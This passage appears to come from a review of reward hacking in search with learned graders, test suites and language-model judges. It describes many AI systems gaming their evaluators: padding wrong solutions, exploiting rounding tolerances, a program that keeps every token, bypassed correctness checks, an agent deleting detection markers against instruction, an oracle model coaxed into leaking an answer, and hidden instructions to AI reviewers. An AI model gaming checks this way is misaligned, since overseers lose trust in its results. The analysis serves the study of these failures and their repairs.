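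A grader can choose a wrong answer because it overrates something peculiar to that answer, which is *random misranking*. It may also reward a feature, such as repeated steps, that raises scores across many problems, which is a repeatable exploit. To tell the two apart, someone has to identify the feature, add it to other answers and see whether their scores rise. Scoring the original answer again doesn't help, because a learned grader normally gives the same text the same score.

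Earlier work left this question mostly open. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues published GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and trained verifiers to choose among sampled solutions. Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization in 2022, but used a large reward model as a proxy for true quality. In 2024 Snell and colleagues checked solutions against the real answers and saw some suspicious ones. Researchers have since used better reward models and up to 10,000 samples per problem, and accuracy still often falls. Most of the language models tested have fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the strongest models of 2026 may fare differently.

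### When true quality rises and then falls

Khalaf and colleagues studied 12,600 responses that a language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote to each of 1,000 instructions. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, stood in for true quality. They trained much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters, to predict which of two responses AlpacaRM would score higher. The training sets ranged from 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, and some had 25 percent label noise to imitate disagreement between human raters.

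In some runs, selecting with a small reward model raised true quality at first and then lowered it. Where the small model disagreed with AlpacaRM throughout, the best choice was not to select at all. Which of the four curves described earlier a search follows depends on how scores relate to quality in general and at the very top:

| Name | Do higher scores generally go with better quality? | Do they still do so among the highest scores? | True quality as n grows |
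|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Yes | Yes | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Yes | No | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | No | Yes | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | No | No | Falls |

Khalaf and colleagues' theorem is too broad in ruling out every other shape. Suppose responses are good if their scores fall between the 50th and 99th percentiles, bad between the 99th and 99.999th, and good again above that. Best-of-10 then returns a good response 90 percent of the time, best-of-1,000 only 1 percent of the time, and best-of-1,000,000 almost always. For best-of-n, the theorem holds if average quality switches between rising and falling at most once as the score increases.

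Grading errors confined to a few top-scoring responses can greatly reduce the quality of the response that search selects. Suppose quality equals a response's score percentile up to 0.95, then falls linearly to zero over the top 5 percent. A single sample has an average quality of 0.48. Best-of-6 averages 0.72, the highest for any number of samples, but best-of-50 averages 0.34, which is worse than not searching.

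Khalaf and colleagues' remedy, *HedgeTune*, looks for the peak. It needs a set of responses with both the grader's scores and true scores, perhaps from a better but more expensive judge. It converts the grader's scores to percentiles, u, estimates the true quality r(u) at each percentile, and solves for the n at which more samples stop helping:

∫ r(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, over u from 0 to 1

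HedgeTune can also tune *soft best-of-n*, which draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ · score). When λ is zero, every response has an equal chance, and when λ is very large, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested the tuned version with a grader they had deliberately made wrong about the top 5 percent of 60,000 responses. From around 50 samples on, its true quality was about 10 percent higher than that of best-of-n.

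That test cannot show what makes a grader err in practice, because the researchers planted the error. The errors in the AlpacaRM test arose naturally, but a curve of average quality does not show whether the overrated responses had anything in common. Those responses were on-prior, though, because the model wrote them all within 12,600 attempts.

### A fall that needs no exploit

A fall in true quality need not come from an exploit, since noise can cause one if it is larger for some outputs than for others. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when this happens on problems with right and wrong answers. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong responses follow two bell curves, with averages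 μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct responses score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy rises and then falls. The best wrong response catches up with the best correct one at roughly:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 · (σ_w − σ_c)²))

If correct responses score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1, then n* is about 260 when the wrong responses' standard deviation is 1.3 and about 270,000 when it is 1.2. A small difference in spread can therefore determine whether accuracy starts to drop within an ordinary budget.

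Yano and colleagues tested six reward models near the top of a public ranking. Their data had 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong responses often varied more. As the number of sampled responses, n, grew, the chance that at least one was correct rose quickly, while the accuracy of the reward models' choices often rose more slowly, leveled off or fell.

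Wrong responses may vary more because there are many ways to be wrong, or because some of them contain a feature that the reward model overrates. Either cause would produce the same curve, so Yano and colleagues' results explain how accuracy can fall without an exploit but do not rule one out.

They also use the formula to decide when to stop sampling. Their method fits two bell curves to the scores of the responses drawn so far, assumes the curve with the higher average belongs to correct responses, and stops once the number of samples passes n*. It needs no answer key, but it draws at least 32 samples first because the formula is unreliable for small numbers. With the reward model most prone to decline, the method beat best-of-n with fewer samples on the data where more sampling lowered accuracy. It did not improve accuracy where more sampling kept helping.

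### Rare wrong answers

In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked at the highest-scoring wrong response to each competition mathematics problem. For most problems, fewer than five samples gave the same final answer as that response. Li and colleagues suggest that reward models learn from a narrow set of typical responses and misjudge unfamiliar ones, which are more likely to appear as more responses are sampled. As the number of samples grew, the reward models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one more often, and accuracy leveled off after about 30 samples.

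These answers are rare but not off-prior, because searches of ordinary size do sample them. The text leading to one may also be ordinary, because a fluent solution with one arithmetic error can end in a number that no other sample reached.

Such isolated errors look more like random misranking than a repeatable exploit. However, wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so even a wrong response chosen at random would often have a rare final answer. Li and colleagues also found that common wrong answers rarely received the top score, but that result also depends on how many wrong samples gave common answers. A clearer test would compare how often the reward model overrates rare and common wrong answers, adjusting for how many of each it scored.

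Their remedy, CRISP, adds up the scores of all responses that reach the same final answer and reuses the opening steps of promising solutions in the next round. With Llama 3.1 8B and a process reward model, it solved 67 percent of competition problems, compared with 62 percent for best-of-n. Pooling scores by answer reduces the influence of any single overrated response, whether the grader missed an arithmetic slip or favored a padded solution, so the improvement does not show why the grader overrated responses.

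The reward models were still useful on hard problems. Li and colleagues compared best-of-128 with a majority vote over the same number of solutions to GSM8K problems. On the easiest problems for the model, a process reward model scored 98.3 percent and voting scored 99.7 percent. On the hardest, the reward model scored 30.6 percent and voting scored 3.2 percent. The correct answer is usually in the minority on hard problems, so voting rarely selects it, but even an unreliable grader sometimes does.

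### Good partial solutions that beam search discards

Beam search relies on a grader to score partial answers before there is a final answer to check. Search with learned value estimates had similar trouble before language models. In 1993, Thrun and Schwartz identified a form of the optimizer's curse in reinforcement learning. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) reviews later work that found deeper tree search with learned values could produce worse decisions.

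*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* compared beam search with repeated sampling on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The researchers used two 7-billion-parameter language models and two kinds of grader: a process reward model and an *outcome value model*, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. Beam search kept b partial solutions at each step and sampled eight continuations of each. The researchers measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one of the b finished solutions was correct.

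With a single finished solution, beam search with the process reward model was more than 20 percentage points ahead on GSM8K. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH. The researchers also kept b at eight and increased only the number of candidates at each step. This extra selection did not improve coverage and sometimes reduced it. However, coverage measures whether a correct solution survives, not which solution the grader would choose.

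To find out why searches failed, the researchers completed each partial solution 4 times on GSM8K or 16 times on MATH. They counted it as promising if any completion reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 percent of the failed searches with the outcome value model, the search generated promising partial solutions at one or more steps but kept none of them. One lucky completion was enough to count, so some of these discarded partial solutions were probably not very good.

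Grading errors hurt search more on hard problems because fewer candidates are promising. If 32 of 64 candidates are promising, a grader can misjudge many of them and still have one in its top eight, but if only two are promising, misjudging both leaves the search with none. With the outcome value model and 32 solutions, beam search trailed repeated sampling by 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and 24 on the hardest. Leaving the hardest level out of the training data widened the gap on that level to 33 points, which suggests that the grader was less reliable on unfamiliar problems. With the process reward model, the same change widened the gap by about one point, from 38 to 39.

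The researchers blame misranking and did not look for a feature shared by the overrated steps, but one of their remedies offers a clue. They replaced the top eight of 64 candidates with eight chosen almost at random. This kept a promising partial solution more often, by about 6 percentage points on MATH and about 11 on the unfamiliar levels. If the grader were informative and its errors were independent and equally large for all candidates, its top eight should have done at least as well as a nearly random eight.

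The errors must therefore have followed some pattern. Several versions of the same wrong step may have received similar high scores and filled all eight places. Scores may also have varied more for wrong steps than for promising ones, as in Yano and colleagues' account of best-of-n. Neither explanation requires a trick that works on other problems, although the experiment does not rule one out.

Another remedy is to complete each partial solution once and grade the result, which improved selection by about 2 to 6 points. Snell and colleagues' *lookahead search* similarly continues a solution for up to k more steps and uses the grader's score at that point to judge the current step. This gives the grader more of the solution to assess, but it won't help if the grader also overrates the continuation.

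### Padding as a repeatable exploit

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, tested directly for exploits that work on many problems. They took correct GSM8K solutions, changed each final answer to a wrong one and edited the text using templates. An evolutionary search made 45 attempts per solution, varying the kind and amount of editing to find edits that raised the process reward model's score. The search succeeded on 17 percent of 107 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used model, when scores were averaged over all steps. The largest increase was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

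The successful edits added fluent steps that claimed to verify the wrong answer, which suggested that confident wording had fooled the model. A second experiment showed otherwise. Padding with no real content also raised scores, while corrupting the arithmetic or removing steps without adding padding never did. The mechanism is simple. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and someone adds m steps with an average score of s, the overall average changes by:

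(m / (k + m)) · (s − r)

Suppose four steps score 0.85 each and a wrong one scores 0.10, for an average of 0.70. Adding ten harmless steps that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.87. The wrong step is still there, but it now makes up one-fifteenth of the steps being averaged instead of one-fifth.

Using the lowest step score instead of the average prevents this, because adding steps cannot raise the minimum. With the minimum, the search found only one successful edit on the GSM8K problems. It found 19 on a set of harder problems, but the largest score increase was 0.02, compared with 0.23 under averaging. No edit raised another process reward model's score by more than 0.005. Even with the vulnerable model and averaging, scores rose by more than 0.1 on only about 4 percent of the GSM8K problems.

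Padding resembles the older exploits more closely than anything in the best-of-n experiments does, because anyone can reuse it and it exploits a specific flaw in the scoring. It is also fluent text that a language model could easily write. But Shihab and Afrin's padding came from templates, so they do not show how often a model would produce it unprompted or how often a search would select it.

The empty, repetitive steps in Snell and colleagues' searches are useful evidence here because the language model wrote them itself. Their beam search used scores for individual steps, so the averaging formula cannot explain why the search kept those steps. They may have scored well just because they contained no errors. The very short solutions may have scored well for a similar reason, since they had fewer steps in which the grader could find a mistake. These examples show that search can select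 such text, but they don't show how much of the lost accuracy this caused.

Clearer exploits appear when developers use reinforcement learning to train a model against a learned grader. Models have learned to give almost empty responses (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026), append unrelated problems they could solve (*ScalePRM*, 2025), or switch to a memorized solution of an easier problem (*PAPO*, 2026). The last two kinds of response are fluent, so learned graders clearly can misjudge fluent text in repeatable ways. But training made these responses common, and a search that samples from a model not trained against the grader might hardly ever find them. The same caution applies to attacks that optimize text directly against a grader, such as those in *Reward Under Attack* (2026).

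### Choosing more typical responses

If graders are least reliable on unusual responses, a search can trust them less there. This is *pessimistic selection*, which lowers a response's score when the grader's judgment is uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* applies it to best-of-n by training a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The second network predicts poorly on unfamiliar text, so its error serves as a penalty:

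adjusted score = reward score − λ · (prediction error)²

The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, a small reward model called OASST, and up to 512 samples. The researchers trained the second network only on GSM8K but also tested it on competition mathematics (MATH-500) and a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each entry below gives the highest accuracy at any sample size, then the accuracy at 512 samples.

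| Problems | Reward score alone | Reward score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline. On the two harder sets, choosing the most typical response without the reward model worked best. This supports Li and colleagues' suggestion that reward models misjudge unfamiliar responses, although every response here was among 512 ordinary samples.

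A misjudged answer can look ordinary. In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. One response correctly calculates that David does 100 pounds, but then takes half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's, and so gives a difference of 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model ranked this response near the top of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

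The researchers conclude that reward models favor long, detailed responses whether or not they are correct. That would be a repeatable exploit, but they illustrate it with only two responses. The laundry response also didn't give its final answer in the required format. If the reward model favored responses without that format, and the accuracy check rejected them, some of the apparent decline would come from formatting rather than bad reasoning. Adding detail to wrong answers while keeping the format fixed, much as Shihab and Afrin did with padding, would test the researchers' explanation.

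Pessimistic selection can reduce losses from both random misranking and exploits, even when no one knows which is responsible. Like InferenceTimePessimism, it has the greatest downside on hard problems, where correct solutions are themselves unusual.

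## Search scored by tests and evaluation code

In most of the older cases, a test suite or evaluation program ran each candidate and measured the result. Most searches that use a language model to write code are still scored this way. The flaws in these evaluators are ordinary programming mistakes or gaps in what they check, and searches with language models have exploited the same kinds of flaws as the older searches did, sometimes in nearly the same way.

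### Wrong programs that pass the tests

The simplest search of this kind samples programs until one passes a set of tests. As explained earlier, a larger budget does not make the returned program more likely to be correct on any one task. If the model writes a correct program with probability c and a wrong program that passes with probability w, the returned program is correct with probability c / (c + w).

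Across a mixture of tasks, a larger search budget can make passing programs more likely to be wrong. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with each sample having an 80 percent chance of being correct and a 2 percent chance of being wrong but passing the tests. For the other half, which are hard, those chances are 1 percent and 4 percent. With one sample per task, about 7 percent of the programs that pass are wrong. With unlimited samples, about 41 percent are wrong, because every hard task now yields a passing program and four in five of those are wrong. The share of all tasks with a correct program rises from about 40 percent to a limit of about 59 percent. A stronger model that solves 65 percent of the tasks on its first attempt therefore solves more than the weaker model can with any number of samples.

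Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan described this ceiling in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024). They selected programs with the standard tests of two coding benchmarks and checked them with larger test sets. Programs that passed the standard tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models, so some weak models could not match a strong model's first-attempt accuracy however many samples they drew. Current models solve nearly all of those benchmark tasks, so the ceiling there is now close to 100 percent, but it matters wherever c is small.

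Many of these wrong programs are genuine attempts to solve the task that mishandle a case the tests leave out. They still count as exploits because their scores depend on a gap in the tests. GenProg, which could almost never write a correct repair, was an extreme example.

Search can also produce programs that fail a clear instruction if the tests don't check it. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n-by-n grid except for one square in each row and column. The prompt asked for a method that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares, such as 16 and 25. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for perfect squares. The researchers tested one of them on other sizes, where it was unreliable. They knew which sizes they had scored, but the scoring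 gave no advantage to programs that also worked for other sizes.

### AlphaEvolve's mathematical exploits

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36. Tao, a mathematician who worked on the experiments, describes the system in *math discovery at scale* (2025) as "extremely good" at finding exploits in the scoring code.

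AlphaEvolve found one of these exploits while working on a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The problem is whether a convex polygon can have, for every corner, four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Computers normally store distances as rounded numbers, so the first evaluator accepted distances that agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the points in almost the same spot, which made their distances close enough to pass without being equal.

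A polygon with eight corners shows why this works. Four corners are in a tiny cluster, and the other four are in a second cluster far away. If the corners in a cluster are within a billionth of a unit of each other, their distances from any corner in the other cluster differ by at most a billionth of a unit. An evaluator that ignores such small differences accepts the polygon as an answer to Erdős's question.

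The researchers changed the score so that crowding points together no longer improved it. They fixed the polygon's overall width and divided each corner's error by the square of the shortest side. If the corners of a cluster are a distance δ apart, the error may shrink in proportion to δ, but the divisor shrinks in proportion to δ², so the scaled error grows as the points move together. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew were possible, but it found none with four.

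This flaw involves numerical precision, like the overflow that made Feldt's violent aircraft brakes look gentle. The researchers guarded against similar flaws in other problems. One problem was to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width so that each touches all the others. A search can exploit rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so the evaluator required every contact to lie inside a cube 100 units wide. AlphaEvolve then found seven cylinders that touch to extremely high accuracy, consistent with an earlier proof that such an arrangement exists.

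The moving-sofa problem left room for a flaw closer to those in simulated physics. It asks for the largest flat shape that can slide around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a series of positions, and the evaluator started with a large shape and removed every part that left the corridor along the way. If the evaluator had checked only the listed positions, a shape could have cut through the wall between two of them. Cheney's soft robots similarly sank into the ground during a long time step.

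The researchers blocked this exploit in advance by counting only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then came within 0.02 percent of the best possible area. In a three-dimensional version, it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs. The researchers estimate the true volume at 1.84, so the strict scoring gave a slightly low figure, but one still above the earlier designs.

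These cases show that using a language model does not prevent search from exploiting numerical flaws, but they are weaker evidence of what the model itself tends to write. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, the model writes programs that run their own numerical searches. An ordinary optimizer set to make distances equal could push points together even if the model never proposed it. Tao doesn't say whether the model or a program's internal search first produced the clusters.

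Other experiments showed the influence of the model's prior. On problems where the bell curve was already known to be the best function, AlphaEvolve often proposed it almost at once, and the researchers had to disguise such problems heavily before it would try anything else. It also proposed versions of the bell curve for problems whose best answer nobody knew, and some of these slightly improved on published results. Depending on the problem and the evaluator, the same system proposed standard human answers or exploited rounding errors. Tao does not report how many problems AlphaEvolve found exploits in, so the exploit rate across the 67 experiments is unknown.

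### A missing slice in a cache-eviction program

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, the source of the earlier example of a program that kept everything, includes the faulty code and reports scores before and after its repair. While a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache. Long prompts make this cache very large, so an eviction policy selects which tokens to drop from it. The search evolved these policies as short Python programs.

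OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, ran the search, and a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters wrote the edits. The evaluator gave a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, tasks such as finding facts hidden in a long text, and measured how well it did with only the tokens the policy kept. In the final test, the policy was supposed to keep 12 percent of the tokens, or about 491 of 4,096.

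In simplified form, the code that chose the tokens was:

```
k = budget
order = argpartition(scores, -k)
return order[-k:]
```

The first line sets k, the number of tokens to keep. The second reorders the positions of all the tokens so that the k with the highest scores come last, without removing any. The third uses the slice `[-k:]` to return only the last k positions and discard the rest.

An edit removed the slice, so the program returned every position in a different order. The evaluator treated the list as the tokens to keep and never checked its length. Two of four runs produced such a program, and both programs scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for a model with no compression. When the researchers restored the slice, one scored 68.2 and the other 27.0.

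The 41-point difference did not affect the search's scores, because a program that keeps everything gets the same result whatever rule it uses to score tokens. Selection could therefore no longer favor good rules over bad ones. With its slice restored, the first program was about as good as four existing methods, which scored between 65.5 and 70.6. The second was worse than every existing method in the comparison.

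The researchers' best policy, FRC, did much better, scoring 84.6 on the same test. It combines three measures of how much attention the model pays to a token: attention from the end of the prompt, attention to the token's neighborhood, and the strongest attention from any one group of the model's attention heads. The four runs started from a program that used other measures, and in 2,000 iterations no evolved program used any of FRC's three, although the interface listed them among the 17 that a program could use.

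The search therefore found the flaw and missed the intended improvement. Removing the slice took one small deletion from an existing line, while reaching FRC's family of designs required adding measures that were not yet in the program. People made that change by surveying published methods and writing a new starting program, which scored about 91.2 when allowed to keep 17 percent of the tokens. Evolution then adjusted the new program's weights and added about 0.2 points.

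A separate run of 1,500 iterations did reach the better family. Its starting program gave the model the names of FRC's measures. At iteration 1,073 the best program combined exactly those three and scored 90.7 on the search's own test. By iteration 1,264 a program without the slice had replaced it, with a score of 95.6. This is more troubling than the earlier failures because an exploit displaced a good solution that the search had already found. Only one of the three long runs finished, so it isn't clear how often a search would reach the better family.

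### Was the missing slice deliberate?

A capable programmer might remove the slice on purpose after noticing that the evaluator did not count tokens, but a careless one might also leave it out by accident. The resulting program is the same, so we can't tell from the score which happened.

An accident is enough to explain the results. If the model drops the slice by mistake once in every 1,000 edits, a run of 500 edits has about a 39 percent chance of including the mistake, and a run of 1,500 has about a 78 percent chance. Two exploits in four short runs and one in a long run fit those figures well. Selection removes most coding mistakes because they crash the program or lower its score, but this one raised the score to nearly the maximum, so selection kept the program containing it as a parent for later ones.

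The fit does not rule out a deliberate exploit, because a model that removed the slice on purpose once in 1,000 edits would produce the same pattern. The model was fairly small, and the long run used a version that did not reason before answering, which makes an accident more plausible. In that run, the slice was in code that the model was not supposed to change. Removing it would suggest intent if the model knew about the restriction, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the prompt specified which code the model could edit.

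Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving the model the same program thousands of times, sometimes with a statement that the evaluator rejects lists of the wrong length. If the model drops the slice out of carelessness, it would do so about equally often with or without the statement, unless the statement also made it more careful. If it drops the slice on purpose, it would mostly stop when given the statement, because the exploit would no longer work.

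Whether exploits begin as mistakes or as deliberate attempts affects what to expect from better models. If most begin as mistakes, models that make fewer mistakes should produce fewer exploits, and a stronger model may also find the intended improvement before it finds an exploit. If models write exploits deliberately, a better understanding of the evaluator could make exploits more common. In either case, a long search can find an exploit even if models very rarely write one. An exploit that began as an accident would directly support the argument from selection, because it would require no knowledge of how to cheat.

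### Exploits in other program searches

Similar bookkeeping errors appeared with a stronger model. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) had Claude Opus 4.5 evolve rules for ordinary storage caches, which keep frequently used data in fast memory. A simulator measured how often the data a program needed was already in the cache. Each stored object also needs a few bytes for its records, and the simulator used whatever number of bytes the evolved code reported.

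After 50 iterations, several rules, including the best one, reported 16 bytes per object while using up to 40. The simulator therefore let them store more objects than the cache could hold, which raised their scores. The false figure makes room for about 21 percent more objects if they are 100 bytes each, but only about 0.6 percent more if they are 4,096 bytes each. With the figure corrected, the best rule still did 1.2 to 13.7 percent better than a simple baseline that removes the oldest object first.

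Dwivedula and colleagues also had a coding agent write ten rules independently and let it edit the whole simulator. Four of the rules changed internal counters that they were only supposed to read. The researchers class these changes as violations but do not say that the changes raised the scores, so they are weaker evidence of exploits than the false byte counts.

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary program search, had made some GPU code 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users soon found that some of the results were not real. The company acknowledged that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the check for correct answers. GenProg also got around a correctness check when it deleted the file of trusted output.

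The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system, repeatedly rewrites the code of a coding agent while the language model behind the agent stays fixed. Its developers wanted to stop the agent from falsely claiming that it had run tests, and their evaluator detected these claims partly from special markers in the agent's log. One version of the agent got a high score by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an explicit instruction not to. That instruction makes the removal harder to explain as a slip, though intent still isn't certain.

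The new exploits fit the categories for the older ones:

| Kind of flaw | Older search | Search with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | A braking force too large to store counted as zero | Distances between crowded points counted as equal |
| Simulated physics | Robots sank into the ground between time steps | A sofa could have cut through a wall between positions, but strict scoring prevented it |
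| Scoring pipeline | A program deleted the trusted output | Cache rules reported too few bytes |
| Gap in the wording of the goal | A web server passed its tests after losing a feature | An eviction policy kept every token |

Search against an automatic evaluator can also produce results that still perform well when scored somewhat differently. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The evaluator combined the rates of missed attacks and false alarms. One resulting design outperformed the other probes in the researchers' own comparison, which weighted the errors somewhat differently from the search.

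In the same experiments, probes trained from different random starting points varied widely in performance, and choosing the best on one set of prompts also gave better results on a separate test set. Some of the variation therefore reflected real differences in quality, so selecting the top scorer is not always harmful even when luck affects the scores.

### How well repairs to evaluators hold

Exact arithmetic is the most reliable fix for numerical flaws, because it leaves no tolerance to exploit. When Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to arrange points and lines so that as many points as possible lie on lines, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with fractional slopes and intercepts. The evaluator could then check exactly whether a point was on a line. This restriction kept the search from finding arrangements that don't exist on a whole-number grid.

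When exact calculation is impractical, an evaluator can score a result by the worst value its possible error allows. Tao recommends interval arithmetic, which calculates a range guaranteed to contain the true answer. Suppose a coarse calculation gives a score of 1.00 with a possible error of 0.20, and a finer one gives 0.95 with a possible error of 0.01. The coarse result counts as 0.80 and the fine one as 0.94, so the search can't benefit from careless measurement. AlphaEvolve could even choose how finely to divide a function for measurement, as long as the score allowed for the error in this way. The method protects the score only if the error bound is correct, and someone has to work out that bound for each problem.

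Output checks are simpler. After the missing-slice exploit, the cache-eviction researchers added a check for policies that choose individual tokens. These policies must return exactly the right number of positions, with no repeats and none out of range. The evaluator now rejects any other output as invalid, regardless of its accuracy. This completely stops the known exploit for those policies.

The check is looser for policies that keep tokens in blocks, because the total depends on how the blocks divide the text. The evaluator requires these policies to return a non-empty list with no repeated or out-of-range positions and the same length for every text in a batch. A list of every token could meet these conditions. The protection therefore depends on the code that chooses the blocks, which the model must not be able to change.

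OpenEvolve did not guarantee that. Markers in its programs showed which part the model was allowed to edit, but OpenEvolve also applied edits outside them, which is how the long run lost its slice. The researchers propose rejecting such edits automatically, telling the model about the limit, and having the evaluator check for outputs that keep everything.

Restricting what the model can write prevents more exploits at once, but it can also prevent useful discoveries. In one of Dwivedula and colleagues' tests, a fixed rule picked eight objects and the evolved code only chose which of the eight to remove. This eliminated the false byte counts, but also most of the benefit. The best rule built on a standard method improved on the simple baseline by 0.05 to 7.8 percent, almost exactly the same as the standard method alone.

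The final system, Vulcan, gives the model more useful freedom. Trusted code keeps the records and carries out decisions, while the model writes only the rule that ranks objects or calculates a value. The rule can use averages and other statistics that the trusted code supplies. In particular settings, some of these rules had miss rates as low as half those of existing methods. The model also has to write in a small programming language without direct memory access or unlimited loops, which guarantees that the program stops and doesn't corrupt memory. These guarantees don't cover the score, so a rule could still exploit an evaluator that measures the wrong thing.

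A reviewing agent can look for exploits that nobody has written a check for. AlphaEvolve's reviewer, described earlier, worked before each search began and did not prevent every exploit. An agent that read the winning programs afterward could catch some of the rest, but the search would then depend partly on a language model's judgment.

People often notice an exploit only because its score looks too good. The cache-eviction researchers inspected their programs because 95.6 was suspiciously close to the score without compression. That score would not have stood out in an easier test, where FRC kept 75 percent of the tokens and scored 95.6 without an exploit. The false byte counts would have been harder to notice from the score alone, because even the corrected rule was an improvement.

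## Search scored by a language model

A language-model judge reads a program instead of running it as a test suite does. The candidate goes into the judge's prompt next to the grading instructions, so anything in its text can affect the score, including wording, tone, layout and any instructions addressed to the judge. Language models can change these easily because doing so takes only fluent writing. Exploits of a judge are therefore more likely to be on-prior than exploits of a simulator's rounding errors.

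### What judges respond to

Researchers have shown many such weaknesses by writing the misleading text themselves. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) paired plain, correct answers with wrong ones that cite a scientific paper, claim certainty or have more professional formatting. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added flattery, appeals to authority and other persuasive language to wrong math solutions, and all 14 judges it tested often gave them inflated scores.

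*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that ordinary plausible explanations shifted judges' verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did. Language models often write plausible explanations for their mistakes without being asked.

How much manipulation affects a judge depends on how the judge works. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one candidate sound more confident than another, which shifted verdicts by at most 2 percentage points under the most resistant judging procedure and by 8 to 14 points under the least resistant. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) hid instructions to AI reviewers in scientific papers, and some reviewing systems changed their scores only slightly. One system could detect the hidden text, partly because it also received the pages as images, where the text did not appear.

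In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), language models rewrote papers in a single attempt, and every AI reviewer raised its score more often than it lowered it. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) did search for paraphrases that would raise a paper's score, but only to fool the reviewer, so it doesn't show what a search for better papers would find.

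These experiments show that fluent text can exploit judges, but people chose the tricks or set out to find them, so the results don't show that an ordinary search would find such text. Better evidence comes from searches that were run to solve a task and found a judge's weakness along the way.

### An oracle that gave away the answer

Georgiev and colleagues ran two such searches, in which the programs that AlphaEvolve wrote could call other language models. In the first, a program had to identify hidden mathematical functions and earned 1,000 units of play money for each one it got right. It could pay 1 unit for a function's value at a point, or 10 units to question an "oracle", a language model that had access to the function. It could also pay 10 units for help, such as writing code, from a model without access to the function. The game ended after five wrong guesses.

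At first the search went as the researchers had hoped. Programs asked the oracle simple questions, such as whether the function was periodic, and gave the answers to the other model, which wrote code to find the exact formula. But testing each program on about a hundred functions took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the researchers could only afford a very cheap model as the oracle. They had told the oracle never to reveal the function, but AlphaEvolve found ways to word a question that sometimes made it repeat the formula. The best programs became the ones that got it to do this fastest.

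The program's final answer was correct, so checking it could not reveal the exploit. The flaw was in the oracle, which stated the formula the program was supposed to work out. The researchers fixed this by limiting the oracle's replies to "yes" or "no" and treating any other reply as "yes". The oracle could no longer state the formula, but it still got many of the harder questions wrong. The resulting programs did better than programs that could not call language models, but were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

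### Guards that misread a correct strategy

The other experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind Door A. The prizes are $0, $100 and $110. A program can ask two yes-or-no questions before it opens a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and a program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. Opening a door at random would earn $70 on average.

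AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that guarantees $110 if the guards follow their rules. The program asks a guard how it would answer a question about a door. The liar lies about the false answer it would give, so the two lies cancel out. The third guard either tells the truth both times or lies both times, so its answer is also correct. In practice, the strategy earned only $83, because the cheap models could not reliably follow the convoluted question.

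AlphaEvolve then tried other ways of asking. Georgiev and colleagues list several of them:

| How the program questioned the guard | Average winnings |
|---|---|
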